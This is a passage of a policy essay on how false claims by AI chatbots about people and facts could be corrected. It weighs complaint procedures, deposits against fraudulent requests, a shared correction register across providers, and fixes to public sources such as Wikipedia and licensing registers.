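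The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, calls the first of these rules an apparent effort to stifle complaints and says that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to contact the agencies first. The objection has some force because the barriers also slow down honest people. A phone number is a small obstacle for a company that files thousands of complaints, but a larger one for someone who shares a phone or has none. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the bureau has proposed cutting its complaints staff by 40% from its early 2025 level.

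Identity checks like OpenAI's keep out strangers, but the Swiss financial professional could have passed one easily. Evidence requirements do more against people who lie about themselves. A deposit that the provider refunds unless it finds deliberate fraud could also discourage mass filing. A $20 deposit, for example, would be a small sum for one person, but 50,000 false requests would require $1 million. The deposit would have to be waived for people who can't afford it, and someone independent would have to decide what counts as fraud.

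Publishing correction requests would help outsiders spot abuse and recurring errors. The CFPB, however, plans to stop publishing complaints in people's own words because they are one-sided, according to *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026). Any complaint is one-sided, but without the text, researchers can't see whether hundreds of people are describing the same mistake.

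### Passing a correction on

A delisting applies only to the search engine that grants it, so a person who wants a link removed from both Google and Bing has to ask each one. Google limits delistings to its European services and to searches from the requester's country. The French authority wanted them to apply worldwide, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't require this.

Under American credit law, one successful dispute can correct several files and reach people who have already read the error. If a lender finds that an entry was wrong, it must send the correction to every nationwide credit agency to which it supplied the entry. A person can also have an agency notify employers who received the old report in the past two years and others who received it in the past six months.

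This works because a lender knows which agencies it supplied and sends them data regularly. The newspaper that confused Brekke with a colleague has no list of the companies that trained models on its article. If a model guessed the error, there is no supplier to send out a correction. Two models may both produce made-up suspensions for her, but the dates and reasons will probably differ, so a correction sent to one company may not match the other model's output.

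Errors can spread from one AI system to another. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. A false claim in a Grokipedia biography could therefore appear in answers from other companies' models, even if those models hadn't made the mistake themselves. Someone who got OpenAI to correct ChatGPT would still need to get the Grokipedia entry corrected, or ChatGPT might repeat the claim after a later search.

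### Errors with nobody to complain

Most false model beliefs probably don't concern a living person with a right to complain. For example, hardly any of GPT-4's mistakes in OpenAI's tests on history, mathematics and code could have led to a correction request. The right of rectification covers personal data and defamation law protects reputations, so neither helps with a wrong date for a battle or a wrong dose of a medicine. When German doctors challenged Google's description of an operation, they had to use competition law, and they lost.

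The dead mostly have no such rights either. Grokipedia merged Bill Adair with a baseball player who died in 2002, in an article that gives one man the other's career. Only Adair, who is alive, can object to it under European law. Countries can make exceptions. Manatt describes a Finnish widow who asked Google to delist a forum page accusing her late husband of sex crimes, and Google did so under Finnish data protection law.

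Unlike Brekke, the people affected by such errors usually can't recognise them. A patient asks a chatbot about a dose because they don't know the right one. If the answer is wrong, they may take the wrong dose and never connect the harm with the chatbot. Pharmacists and others who could recognise the error have less reason to ask.

Retracted research shows how many errors individual requests could miss. In the scientific dataset that Gracia examined, about 9,600 retracted papers had no mention of the retraction. A retracted paper's author knows about the retraction but may prefer that people forget it. Patients who rely on the paper's findings don't know they have reason to complain.

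### Letting experts and organisations file

The obvious extension is to let anyone with evidence submit a correction, whether or not the claim is about them. A medical society could report a wrong dose, and a museum could report a wrong date. Each accepted request would also help more people. At the earlier estimate of $179 per correction in a large batch, correcting a claim about Brekke that 300 people ask about each year costs about 60 cents per question in the first year. Correcting a claim about a medicine that a million people ask about costs less than a fiftieth of a cent per question.

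Some people suggest corrections to Grokipedia without having a personal stake in them. Factual updates made up 97% of the suggestions that DiResta and Robertson collected, and the most active contributors worked on thousands of pages. But volunteers choose topics that interest them, so a football club may get more attention than a rare disease. Professional bodies could fill some of these gaps if providers paid them, perhaps a fixed sum for each error they confirm.

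Experts can still have a motive to submit one-sided corrections. A drug manufacturer knows its product better than almost anyone, and would be quick to report a side effect that a model had exaggerated but slower to report one it had left out. On political subjects, each side would submit its own version. The Grokipedia logs contain genuine corrections alongside spam, vandalism and attempts to bias articles. A provider could therefore accept requests from anyone but act only on claims that a reliable source can settle. This would include doses, dates and retractions, but exclude most disputes about why a war began.

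### One register for all providers

If providers shared a register of corrections, Brekke might not have to repeat her request. Each entry would contain the disputed claim, the correct fact, the evidence, a date and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. Providers could retrieve the entry when a user asked about that person, instead of making thousands of edits to the weights. Gracia's experiment supports this design, because the larger models almost always chose a correction that had a date and a label.

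A shared register would greatly help honest people. If five providers each independently accept 80% of valid requests, Brekke has a 33% chance of getting all five to accept hers. If all five follow one register with the same acceptance rate, she has an 80% chance and fills in one form.

By the same calculation, a shared register would also help a fraudster. If each provider wrongly accepts 2% of dishonest requests, the chance of deceiving all five independently is about three in a billion, compared with 2% for one register. In practice, a forged document that fools one company would often fool another, so separate decisions protect the public less than these figures suggest. Still, a shared register would need stricter checks than a single provider's form, a way to appeal, and a public record of changes so that a journalist could object if a true conviction were removed.

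Privacy is a further obstacle. An entry stating that no authority suspended Brekke's licence also reveals to every reader that someone once claimed it was suspended. The register could keep such entries hidden and let providers query them only when a user's question or a model's draft answer matches one. That would protect her better, but journalists could check fewer entries.

The harder problem is getting providers to use a register at all. The legal dataset that Gracia examined lacked nearly all the testable EU corrections, even though these are free and official. A new register for private people would be more expensive to run and less authoritative, so the law would probably have to require providers to consult it.

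### Repairing the public source

Correcting the source needs no agreement among providers, and one edit could reach more products than a dozen correction requests. If an editor corrects a Wikipedia article, every system that retrieves the page can use the new version, and developers may include it in the training data for their next models. DiResta and Robertson report roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI answers, about 70 times as many as of Grokipedia.

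The citation count measures how often AI systems link to Wikipedia, not how quickly correcting a page changes their answers. A model that answers from its weights will keep a learned error until its developer retrains it. Copies of Wikipedia also delay corrections. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) notes research showing that Grokipedia largely copies, rewrites or paraphrases Wikipedia. While Grokipedia was frozen from April to September, it could retain errors that Wikipedia had corrected, and AI systems that cited it could repeat them.

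Wikipedia also can't serve everyone. It has no article on most private people, and Adair points out that its conflict-of-interest rules kept him from improving the article about himself. Its volunteers are already overworked. If companies and politicians learn that changing one sentence can alter several chatbots' answers, they will have more reason to try to influence Wikipedia, and the volunteers will have more work protecting it.

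The licensing authority's register is a better source for a vet. If the authority gives each licence a permanent page that shows the holder's city and current status and that search systems can read, these pages can correct answers about Brekke in every product that searches the web. They can also correct answers about her colleagues, including those who never learn that a chatbot has made a mistake about them.
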